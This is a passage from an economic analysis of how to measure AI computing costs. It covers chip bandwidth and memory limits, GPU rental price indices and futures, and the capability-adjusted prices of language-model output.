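Suppose that each step covers 16 million tokens, each group has 72 B300s, and each chip can send 100 gigabytes per second to other groups. A chip must perform at least 22,500 operations per byte sent to stay fully busy. In a cluster of 20,000 chips, each chip has 86,400 operations to perform per byte sent, so the network isn't a constraint. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, each has only 8,640, so the network limits it to 38% of its peak.

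Developers can avoid some of this by processing more tokens per step, though beyond a certain point larger steps waste computing because the model learns little more from each one. They can also split the model's layers among groups of chips, so that each chip has fewer parameters to synchronise. Both options take engineering effort, and neither would show up in a chip's price per peak operation.

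US export controls provided a partial test of how much interconnect matters. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high speed with at least 600 gigabytes per second of communication bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which used essentially the same silicon as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work to make up for the slower communication. This suggests skilled engineers can work around slow links at that scale, but it provides little evidence about clusters of 200,000 chips or about how much extra DeepSeek's engineering cost.

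Published utilisation figures don't settle the matter either. The Beam report's 21% utilisation on B300s could be due to chips waiting for the network, but also to slow memory access or immature software.

### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Memory mattered less when most training consisted of predicting the next word of existing text, since a chip can process thousands of tokens of known text at once. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and developers adjust it to favour the attempts that score well. The model has to write those attempts one token at a time, so training now includes a lot of work limited by memory bandwidth.

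Counting operations can understate how much chip time generation takes. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for 25% of the operations if the developer trains once on every attempt it generates. But if the chips reach 5% of their peak while generating and 40% while training, generation takes up 73% of the chip time. These utilisation figures are illustrative, but the two shares will differ greatly whenever generation runs much less efficiently than training.

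Long reasoning makes generation less efficient. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which it has to read again for each token it writes. Users can share one copy of the model's parameters, but each conversation needs its own cache.

The table shows the effect for the 100-billion-parameter model on one B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 270 gigabytes of memory for the B300, slightly less than Epoch AI's 288. The parameters leave 70 of the 270 gigabytes free. The cache uses 0.3 megabytes per token, which is plausible for a model of this size. The speeds are upper limits from the roofline rule.

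| Tokens in each conversation | Conversations that fit | Tokens written per second, all conversations | Share of peak operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 233 | 6,600 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 23 | 660 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 59 | 0.5% |

Making conversations 100 times longer cuts the chip's output by a factor of over 100, though its peak speed and price stay the same. If the links between chips were fast enough, spreading the model over eight of them would raise output on the longest conversations from 59 to about 230 tokens per second per chip, because the eight chips would need only one copy of the parameters between them.

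### Ways to move less data

In practice, a chip running a large model serves many conversations at once, which engineers call batching. It reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. With $b$ conversations, the chip does about $b$ operations per byte of parameters, so about 292 conversations would be enough to keep a B300's arithmetic units busy if reading the caches took no time. Batching therefore solves most of the problem for short chats, as the first row of the table shows, but it does much less for long reasoning, because the caches fill the memory after only a few conversations.

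Smaller number formats help in both cases. If the example model used 4-bit parameters and an 8-bit cache, one B300 could hold 14 conversations of 100,000 tokens and write about 415 tokens per second, seven times as many as before. This helps only if the model still gives good answers. Smaller formats usually speed up arithmetic too, so they don't remove the imbalance between arithmetic and memory. On the B300, they worsen it, because moving from 8 to 4 bits roughly triples arithmetic speed but only halves the bytes per number.

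Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them, which cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 20. For one user, it also cuts the data read by about the same factor. But the chips still have to store all trillion parameters. In a large batch, different tokens use different parts of the model, so the chips read most of it anyway. Each part then processes only a twentieth of the tokens on average, so keeping the arithmetic units busy takes a batch 20 times as large as for a model that uses all its parameters, or about 5,800 conversations. Sparse models make AI cheaper, but they save more arithmetic than memory, so memory becomes a larger share of the remaining cost.

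Newer attention methods reduce the data that a model moves when it uses earlier text. Some process the text in small blocks that fit in the fast memory on the chip, so the chip never writes out the full table of comparisons between tokens, which would have 10 billion entries for 100,000 tokens. Other methods shrink the cache by letting several parts of the model share one set of stored results, or by keeping only recent text. The 0.3 megabytes per token in the example already assumes some sharing, and without it the cache could easily be eight times as large.

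These replies show that a price per unit of bandwidth would be a poor substitute for a price per operation. If a better attention method halves the data moved per token, the cost of the work can fall by almost half while the price of bandwidth stays the same. But the replies don't show that bandwidth no longer matters, since developers have responded to cheaper data movement partly by letting models reason for longer.

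### A workload-weighted cost

A better measure would extend the engineering tests proposed earlier as a substitute for hedonic regression, and track the total cost of a fixed mix of tasks on each generation of chips:

$$C_t = \sum_j q_j\, \frac{r_t}{x_{j,t}}$$

Here $q_j$ is the amount of task $j$ in the mix, $x_{j,t}$ is how much of that task one chip completes in an hour, and $r_t$ is the hourly cost of the chip, including its share of the server and network. Arithmetic, bandwidth and interconnect all affect $x$, and the price of memory affects $r$, so the index doesn't need a separate judgment about how much each matters.

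A sensible mix of workloads would include ordinary training on existing text, a round of reinforcement learning, and text generation for both short and long conversations. The weights could start from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between inference and everything else. But the weights depend on the developer, and research computing now includes a lot of text generation.

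Nobody appears to have published such an index for AI hardware, but existing figures give a rough idea of how much it would differ from operations per dollar. The next table divides the work into tasks that depend only on arithmetic speed and tasks that depend only on bandwidth. It applies the long-run trends reported by Del Sozzo and colleagues and, separately, the gains from the H100 to the GB200.

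| Share of initial cost that depends on bandwidth | Fall in cost in the first year, long-run trends | Average fall per year over ten years | Fall in cost from H100 to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% | 44% |
| Half | 18% | 13% | 43% |
| All | 7% | 7% | 41% |

Under the long-run trends, the choice of measure matters a great deal. The cost of the mixed workload falls more slowly each year, because the arithmetic soon becomes cheap and most of the remaining cost depends on bandwidth. For the move from the H100 to the GB200, the choice hardly matters. Operations per dollar was therefore a decent guide to the latest change of generation at 16 bits, at least for work that one chip can do alone, but it could be badly wrong over a decade if bandwidth falls behind again. None of these figures includes the rise in memory prices during 2026.

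Building a real index would take several decisions that the table did not require. Testers would have to fix the response time for each user, because a provider can always lower its costs by making larger batches and letting people wait. They would also have to retest old chips with current software. Otherwise, software improvements would look like cheaper hardware.

The mix of tasks would also need regular updating. Developers design models around the chips they can get, and if bandwidth becomes relatively expensive, they will choose designs that need less of it. An index that still priced a 2024 model in 2027 would miss those changes and overstate the cost of computing. Statisticians handle the same problem in consumer price indices by updating the basket often and linking the results. An AI index would probably need a new basket every year.

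## The case for rental prices

A workload index needs an hourly cost for each chip, and the rental market provides one. Because the rent covers the server, network, building and power, nobody has to estimate those costs separately. Rent also reflects scarcity, which peak operations per dollar doesn't measure. When chips ran short in early 2026, rents rose within weeks. A lab that rents its chips and wants to run one more experiment pays the current rent for the extra hours.

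Rents are hard to interpret, though, because the rent and the purchase price of the same chip can change at very different rates, and published rents for the same chip differ by 40% or more.

### From purchase price to rent

Suppose a company buys a chip for $P$ and rents it out for a year. It could have earned interest at rate $i$ on the money, so it needs to have $P(1+i)$ at the end of the year. Part of that comes from the rent $R$, and the rest from the chip, which the company still owns. Wear reduces the chip's value by a fraction $\delta$, and the market price of such chips changes at a rate $g$. The company breaks even if

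$$R + P(1-\delta)(1+g) = P(1+i)$$

Solving for $R$ and dropping the small product $\delta g$ gives the standard user-cost formula:

$$R = P\,(i + \delta - g)$$

The rent is a fraction of the price, equal to the interest rate plus the rate of wear minus the expected rate of price change, $g$. If owners expect prices to fall, $g$ is negative and the rent goes up, because they have to recover the expected loss in resale value from their customers.

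For example, Epoch AI's 2025 price for an H100 is $26,000. With yearly rates of 10% for interest, 5% for wear and 20% for the fall in price, the chip costs its owner 35% of $26,000, or $9,100 a year. If customers use it 80% of the time, the owner must charge $1.30 an hour to cover this, before power, hosting and networking.

| Expected change in chip prices over the year | Owner's cost for the year | Rent needed per hour at 80% use |
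|---|---|---|
| None | $3,900 | $0.56 |
| −10% | $6,500 | $0.93 |
| −20% | $9,100 | $1.30 |
| −30% | $11,700 | $1.67 |

Rapid technical progress therefore makes rents high relative to purchase prices, even though both fall over time.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI but appears to have a sign wrong. The draft defines $\pi$ as the rate at which the price of AI capital falls relative to other prices, then subtracts it in the main formula. A footnote starts from the standard formula, which implies that $\pi$ should be added. With the minus sign, the owner in the example would pay customers $1,300 a year to use the chip.

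They also argue that under competition, rents and purchase prices fall at the same rate, so a forecaster who sees only rents can infer the trend in purchase prices. The two rates match only if the required return, wear and the expected rate of price change all stay constant, and they differed for the H100. Its purchase price fell about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rent on one-year contracts fell about 21% a year between early 2023 and October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis.

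According to SemiAnalysis, until late 2025 most people in the market expected H100 rents to drop steeply as Blackwell chips arrived, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years. Rents rose instead, and expectations changed abruptly.

The formula can also show what price fall a given rent implies. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives an asking price of $30,750 per GPU for refurbished H100 servers. At $2.35 an hour, the rent on one-year contracts in March 2026, a GPU earns about $20,600 a year. If power, hosting and networking cost 40 cents an hour, the owner keeps about $17,100, or 56% of the asking price. Interest and wear account for 15 percentage points of that, leaving about 40%. The rent alone doesn't show whether owners expected H100 prices to fall that much in a year or were making a large profit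 from scarcity.

### The H100 record

The best-known evidence for the rise in rents comes from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. It sells the full data to subscribers and helps arrange rentals. This work gives it access to private prices, but also a commercial interest in the market. Its one-year series gives the range covering the middle half of contract prices. It also publishes a composite index that combines the survey with the prices of many cloud providers.

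| H100, dollars per GPU-hour | One-year contracts | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 4.77 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | not given |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and reached $2.40 in April. Rents were then back to about their spring 2024 level. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. The surge in memory prices also contributed by making new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them.

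The composite index did not show the rise and was slightly lower in March than in October. The two series also differ over the longer run. Between late 2023 and March 2026, the composite fell about 30% a year and the one-year rent only about 9% a year, even though both describe the same chip and come from the same company.

Much of the recent disagreement comes from how providers sell short-term capacity. They usually set a fixed on-demand price, for renting without a commitment, and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price rises later, if at all. SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. If nobody can rent at the listed price, that price is at best a lower limit on what an extra hour is worth. In the same period, some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible "spot" access to a B200,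 while SemiAnalysis's composite price for that chip was $3.68 in April.

H100 rents were still high in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 an hour for actual deals in mid-October. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* showed an H100 rent of $3.10 on 21 November, after a 7.6% change within a week. These figures cover a different mix of rentals from the one-year series, so they don't continue it, but they make it unlikely that rents had returned to their 2025 low.

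The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes an excess of supply that developed within a few weeks. A forecaster who extrapolated early 2026's rise in rental prices would have been assuming that the shortage would last for years.

### Why rental indices disagree

Several companies now publish rental indices based on different kinds of prices. Ornn's index tracks live-traded spot prices (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Silicon Data combines prices from cloud companies, data centers and private rental deals (杨, *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* uses prices that providers post publicly and leaves out negotiated deals.

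| H100 measure, autumn 2026 | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Transaction index, mid-October (EconoTimes) | 2.74 |
| Silicon Data index, 21 November | 3.10 |
| Posted price with a commitment, early November (Sarı) | 3.26 |
| Advertised price, mid-October (EconoTimes) | 3.53 |
| Posted on-demand price, early November (Sarı) | 3.92 |

The highest figure is 43% above the lowest, a bigger gap than the rise in one-year rents from October 2025 to March 2026. Comparing one index's figure from last year with another's from this year could easily suggest a surge or a collapse that never happened.

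Part of the gap is the difference between what sellers ask and what buyers pay. In mid-October, advertised prices were 29% above the transaction index. Large customers negotiate, and the providers that advertise prices may not do most of the business.

The choice of providers can matter even more. On 5 November, Sarı found H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, for $2.09 an hour at one provider and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. If an index averages prices, moving 5% of its weight from the cheaper provider to Azure would raise it by 58 cents an hour. Some of the gap reflects quality, because the offers differ in networking, support and availability.

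CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method for indexing on-demand prices, deals with this by excluding the giant cloud companies. It covers 15 smaller providers, many of them "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Every listing gets equal weight, but no provider's total weight can exceed 25%. The index is easy to reproduce, but a provider with many listings counts for more than one with a few huge contracts.

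Rules for removing errors can also hide real price rises. CF Benchmarks' draft suspends a provider whose average price changes by more than 33% between calculations, and readmits it once its price is within 30% of the median. If the median is $3.00 and a provider raises its price from $2.90 to $4.00, it stays suspended until the median reaches about $3.08. The index would exclude the first provider to raise its price sharply in a shortage until others raised theirs.

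An average across several chips can also rise or fall because the chips on offer change. Sarı's median on-demand rent for the newest group of GPUs rose 157%, from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group contains Nvidia's B200, B300 and RTX 5090 and AMD's MI300X. The MI300X was probably the only one of the four on the rental market in October 2024, and it rented for $2.92 in November 2026. If so, its rent rose about 38%, and most of the increase in the median came from adding expensive new chips.

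As with purchase prices, the remedy is to compare like with like. Sarı compares the spot and on-demand prices of the same chip at the same provider in the same month. For the group that includes the H100, the median spot discount was 46%. The B300's median posted price with a commitment, $5.02, is also 46% below its median on-demand price of $9.32, but the two medians come from different sets of providers, so the gap isn't a measured discount.

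### The price of a shorter commitment

Most renting, measured by value, is done under contracts of several months or more. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared what data center operators earn per megawatt and found that the buyer's commitment has a large effect on the price. The last column of the table converts these earnings to a price per chip, using SemiAnalysis's figure of about 24,000 GB300s for 50 megawatts. The conversion is rough because the contracts may cover other chips and define a megawatt differently.

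| Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Equivalent rent per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| IREN, recent three-year contracts | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.40 |
| Nscale average, five years | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The short-term figure is close to Sarı's posted on-demand price of $9.32 for a B300, a similar chip, so the conversion seems reasonable. In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a figure of $40 billion a year for the revenue from a gigawatt of AI infrastructure. Operators earn at that rate on short contracts, but the five-year contracts bring in less than half as much.

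Expected price falls explain some of the difference. A five-year contract at a fixed rent covers the later years, when the chip will be worth less. If rents fall 24% a year (the earlier example's 20% price fall combined with its 5% wear) and the interest rate is 10%, a fair five-year rent is about 35% below the first year's rent. That would reduce $9.50 to about $6.20, still well above any of the five-year contracts. The rest could be due to scarcity that both sides expect to pass, the owner's lower risk with a guaranteed customer, or both. Some of the cheaper contracts may also date from before the rise in rents.

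The cost of a rental contract also depends on when the customer pays. SemiAnalysis's contract prices typically assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. At 10% interest, this prepayment adds about 1% to the cost of a one-year contract and about 6% to the cost of a five-year one. In a shortage, sellers can ask for more money up front instead of a higher rent, so an index that doesn't include changes in payment terms could understate a price rise.

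### Compute futures

Futures markets could eventually give forecasters a market estimate of later rental prices. A future is a contract whose payoff depends on a price at a later date. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 rental prices. Another exchange operator, ICE, announced plans for futures on Ornn's index that would be settled in cash rather than by delivering computing.

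CME missed its October date because it lacked approval from the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's head, Terry Duffy, had complained about the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. By late October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for views on compute derivatives, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

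Futures on GPU-hours would be more informative about traders' expectations than oil futures are, because unused GPU-hours can't be stored. If the futures price of oil is much higher than today's price, traders can buy oil now, store it and sell it later, which pulls the two prices together. Traders can't do this with GPU-hours, so, as 杨 notes, the usual formula linking current and future commodity prices doesn't carry over directly. A GPU futures price would depend on the price traders expect, plus or minus a premium for bearing risk.

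Silicon Data already publishes estimated forward prices up to 36 months ahead. If rents fall 24% a year and the interest rate is 10%, as assumed earlier, the first three years of rent make up about two-thirds of a chip's value. Reliable forward prices over that period would make it much easier to tell whether a high rent reflects a passing shortage or a fast expected fall in the chip's value. But with little trading, forward prices may be no better than the forecasts of whoever calculates them.

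### Rent per unit of work

An hour on a B200 costs more than twice as much as an hour on an H100, but the B200 also does more work. To compare them, a forecaster has to divide the rent by performance. The table uses Silicon Data's rents for 21 November 2026 and each chip's peak 16-bit speed. The A100 is Nvidia's leading chip from 2020.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Rent per $10^{18}$ peak operations |
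|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.64 | 312 | $1.46 |
| H100 | $3.10 | 989 | $0.87 |
| B200 | $6.94 | 2,250 | $0.86 |
| B300 | $7.59 | 2,250 | $0.94 |

On this measure, the B200 offers renters almost no saving over the H100, even though Blackwell chips offered buyers about 1.8 times as many operations per dollar. Customers who can choose either chip will pay more for the faster one, so competition among them pushes rents toward the same price per unit of work. If Nvidia doesn't raise its own prices to match, the benefit goes to whoever can get the chips at Nvidia's price. At Silicon Data's November rent, a B200 rented out all year would earn about $61,000, while a GB200 cost roughly $36,000 in 2025. The rent has to cover much more than the chip, but the gap is still very large.

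Renters seem to have gotten more computing for their money in the spring. SemiAnalysis's composites put the B200 at $3.68 in April 2026 and the H100 at $2.80 in March, which made an operation about 42% cheaper on the B200 than on the H100. If the two companies' indices are comparable, the H100's rent rose about 11% between spring and November while the B200's nearly doubled. Tracking only the H100 would have missed most of this change, though its size is uncertain because the indices use different methods.

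The investor Tunguz found a change in the same direction on Ornn's index. The B200 cost $0.28 an hour more than the H200 in November 2025 and $1.80 more by spring. Tunguz treats the wider gap as a sign that older chips were losing value. That seems wrong for this period, because one-year rents for the closely related H100 were rising in the same months. Renters wanted both generations and would pay much more for the new one.

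Peak 16-bit speed is only a rough way to adjust for performance. SemiAnalysis says H100s can offer the best value for some training, while GB300 racks are best for serving large sparse models. If a training job reached 40% of peak on an H100 and 30% on a B200, $10^{18}$ useful operations would cost $2.18 on the H100 and $2.86 on the B200. For a job that depends on the B200's extra memory, the B200 could easily be cheaper. A workload index would capture differences in both utilization and memory.

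### Earlier cloud prices and training costs

Economists had tried to adjust rental prices for quality before the AI boom. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2018) built hedonic indices from Amazon's cloud prices between 2009 and 2016. The quality-adjusted price of processing fell about 7% a year, and the decline sped up from 2014, when Amazon faced more competition from Microsoft and Google. Part of the faster decline may therefore reflect thinner margins rather than better technology.

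*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training on both owned and rented hardware. The ownership estimate added energy costs to the share of the hardware's value that each run used up, while the rental estimate multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices. Renting was roughly twice as expensive, but costs grew at similar rates under both methods, around 2.5-fold a year.

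A hypothetical run on 25,000 H100s for 100 days shows how large the difference can still be. It takes 60 million GPU-hours.

| How the run is priced | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost | $1.83 | $110 million |
| One-year contract, April 2026 | $2.40 | $144 million |
| Posted on-demand price, November 2026 | $3.92 | $235 million |

The owner's cost is based on the earlier example's percentages and on constant use of the chip. It includes an extra 38% of the chip's price for the rest of the server, plus 40 cents an hour for power, hosting and networking.

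The choice of price affects estimates of growth because the ratio between these prices can change. SemiAnalysis's composite was 2.2 times the one-year rent in late 2023 but only 1.2 times in March 2026. If training costs measured with one-year rents grew 3.5-fold a year over that period, the costs of the same runs measured with the composite would grow only 2.7-fold a year.

### Labs that own chips or hold long contracts

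One objection to rental prices is that leading labs don't buy much computing by the hour. Google and Meta own most of theirs, and the labs that rent dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover tens of thousands of chips. A lab that agreed on a price before the shortage keeps paying that price during it. The hourly price of one H100 on a neocloud's website is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a lab gets for its total spending.

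The current rental price is more useful for decisions about the next hour. A lab that pays $2.30 an hour under an old contract, but could sublet the chip for $4, gives up $4 for every hour it uses the chip itself. SemiAnalysis reports that some renters have divided up their clusters and sublet them. The same reasoning applies to Google, which offers some of its own chips to outside customers. It applies less well to a lab whose contract forbids subletting, or one that owns so many chips that renting them all out would push the market price down.

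Leading labs also rent some capacity on short terms. Cape Fear Advisors cites an estimate by the bank HSBC that Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX between $22 million and $50 million per megawatt a year, under deals that can be ended on 90 days' notice after an initial period. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs have also been renewing their H100 and H200 contracts and renting extra chips for less than four years, which keeps those chips from other customers.

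How much a shortage raises a lab's average cost depends on the share of its chips on long-term contracts. If a lab has 90% of its chips on five-year contracts at $2.30 an hour and rents the rest at $4.75, it pays $2.55 on average. If the short-term rent, which is the price of an extra hour, doubles to $9.50, the average rises by only about 19%, to $3.02.

Because labs are growing fast, they are more exposed to current rental prices than this suggests. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so about two-thirds of it was always less than a year old. Even if every contract lasted five years, most of the capacity would have been priced fairly recently. What labs pay lags behind current prices mainly because they sign contracts before the chips are ready. By spring 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or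 September.

A forecast of a lab's total computing should therefore use the prices in its own contracts, weighted by capacity, and the cost of ownership for any chips it owns. Current rents better indicate what it would pay to expand, if they are for the chips and contract length it would choose. Since labs rarely publish their contracts, estimates per megawatt like Cape Fear Advisors' may be closer to what they pay than any hourly index.

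## The case for pricing AI output at fixed capability

Rental contracts determine what a lab pays for computing, but its customers buy the output of its models. A company that uses AI to fix software bugs has no reason to care whether a fix became cheaper because of a faster chip, a smaller model or a thinner profit margin. The price of a fixed level of AI performance reflects changes in all three.

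Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI needs pricing at fixed capability more than earlier computing did. Statisticians could price personal computers and their software separately because they were distinct products. A working AI model combines chips, model design, data and training, and the gains often come from how these fit together. An index of chips alone, or of software alone, would miss part of the improvement.

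*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5, its flagship eleven weeks earlier, cost $5 and $30. Luna did better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks reported for both models. If Luna uses no more tokens than GPT-5.5, the price of work resembling those nine fell by 80% in under three months, and no chip became five times cheaper in that time. But Luna scored 41.3% on a test of recalling details from long texts, against 81.5% for GPT-5.5, so the price did not fall for customers who need that skill.

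### Launch prices of leading models

Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 models from five developers, released between March 2023 and March 2026. They averaged each model's input and output prices equally, which gives $45 per million tokens for GPT-4, their starting point. They then divided each price $p_t$ by the model's score $E_t$ on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

$$I_t = 100 \times \frac{p_t / E_t}{p_0 / E_0}$$

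They fitted a trend to the logarithm of each series. They gave thirteen mainstream models full weight and six expensive ones, such as Claude 3 Opus and o1, a quarter weight. They left out DeepSeek R1, a very cheap Chinese model, as a competitive shock, and GPT-5.2 Pro as a specialist product. Token prices fell 24.5% a year, with a 95% interval from a 46% fall to a 6% rise. The capability-adjusted price fell 38.5% a year, with an interval from a 14% fall to a 56% fall.

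With so few models, one expensive release can change the trend a lot. Putting GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out at the end of the period, back at full weight cuts the fall in token prices to about 9%. Doing the same with DeepSeek R1 changes the fall only slightly, to about 26%, because it came out near the middle.

### The cheapest model in each tier

Korinek and McKelvey instead track the cheapest model in each tier of benchmark performance. They use weekly prices per million input tokens from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between many developers' models. They then combine the monthly changes in each tier's lowest price into a chained Fisher index, which averages an index weighted by the earlier month's quantities with one weighted by the later month's. A new tier enters only in the month after its first model appears, so the launch of an expensive flagship doesn't count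 as a price rise.

This index falls about 97% a year, so each year a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens at the same level of performance. But models have also started writing longer answers. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the length of answers to benchmark questions grows 2.2-fold a year, so a dollar buys $35 / 2.2 \approx 16$ times as many answers. Their final price for AI output falls 94% a year. This correction is rough because customers pay the output price for longer answers, while the index tracks the input price. The correction also applies the same trend in length to every tier.

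They use a different deflator for training. According to research they cite on algorithmic progress, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year, so they count each unit of training compute as producing about three times as much as it did the year before.

### The cost of running a benchmark

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid a separate correction for length by pricing the whole job. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they estimated

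$$\ln(\text{cost}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the benchmark that model $i$ gets right and $t$ is time in years. The transformation of the score makes gains near 100% count for more, so that going from 90% to 95% is worth about as much as going from 50% to 68%. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year.

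Their main estimates use only "Pareto" models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, Pareto models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

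Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. That uncertainty matters because coding is one of the main reasons people buy AI.

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host. Competition should keep profits on these models small, so their prices should follow costs more closely. The cost of open-weight Pareto models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Removing an assumed 30% yearly fall in hardware costs leaves a factor of slightly over 3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and the use of large models to train small ones.

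The threefold figure depends heavily on the choice of models. With all open-weight models, the factor after the hardware adjustment is 1.9 on AIME and only 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. The Pareto sample makes sense for a customer who always picks the best deal, but it builds some decline into the data. Even if costs varied at random around a constant level, the record lows would keep falling for a while. A factor of three per year is plausible, but this evidence isn't enough to establish it.

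### Dividing a price by a capability score

A more basic problem with Bontadini and colleagues' adjustment is that the ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI calculates raw scores, then scales and shifts them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It warns that absolute ECI values mean nothing by themselves, although the differences between them are meaningful. A model that scores 150 therefore can't be called 15% better than one that scores 130.

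If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the differences between models' scores would be the same, but the ratios would change. GPT-4's score would be 25.8 instead of 125.8, and GPT-5 would count as 1.94 times as capable as GPT-4 instead of 1.19 times. With the same models and prices, the capability-adjusted price would fall about 45% a year instead of about 30%.

The method gives that 30% when it uses Epoch AI's actual scores, which is well below the published 38.5%. The draft describes ECI growth of 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, or 6% to 12% a year on a score of about 130. Increasing the fall from 24.5% to 38.5% would take growth of about 23%, or 30 points, a year.

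The numbers in the draft's appendix show where the gap comes from. Dividing the draft's token index by its capability-adjusted index gives the ratio of each model's score to GPT-4's. Readers can compare these ratios with the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Token index | Adjusted index | Implied ratio to GPT-4's score | Ratio from Epoch AI's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
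| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 14.8 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 1.75 | 1.19 |

The two rows imply different scores for GPT-4, about 96 in the first and about 86 in the second, while Epoch AI gives 125.8. The appendix also dates GPT-5 to January 2026, though OpenAI released it in August 2025. Rerunning the regression with Epoch AI's scores, and with estimates for three models missing from its list, gives a fall of about 30% a year. *Our AI work* (Haskel, 2026), a web page by one of the draft's authors, also gives 30% in its summary of the version presented in May 2026, but doesn't explain the change. The 30% figure is more credible than 38.5%, but it still depends on the arbitrary zero.

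A sounder method would use differences in ECI, multiplying quality by a fixed factor for each extra point, but someone has to decide how much a point is worth. According to Epoch AI, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, when the index launched. The models in the draft gained about 11 points a year. If doubling the time horizon makes a model twice as valuable, quality rose about 4.6-fold a year and the adjusted price fell about 84%. If five extra points make a model worth only 10% more to buyers, the adjusted price fell about 39%.

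Zhu estimates the value of capability from posted prices, using a hedonic regression and a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. The quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the yearly fall from 59% to 32%. Two scales that rank models almost identically can therefore give different rates of price decline.

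### Why the estimates differ

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that the quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter falls about 70% a year. In an older study, *LLM inference price trends*, Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

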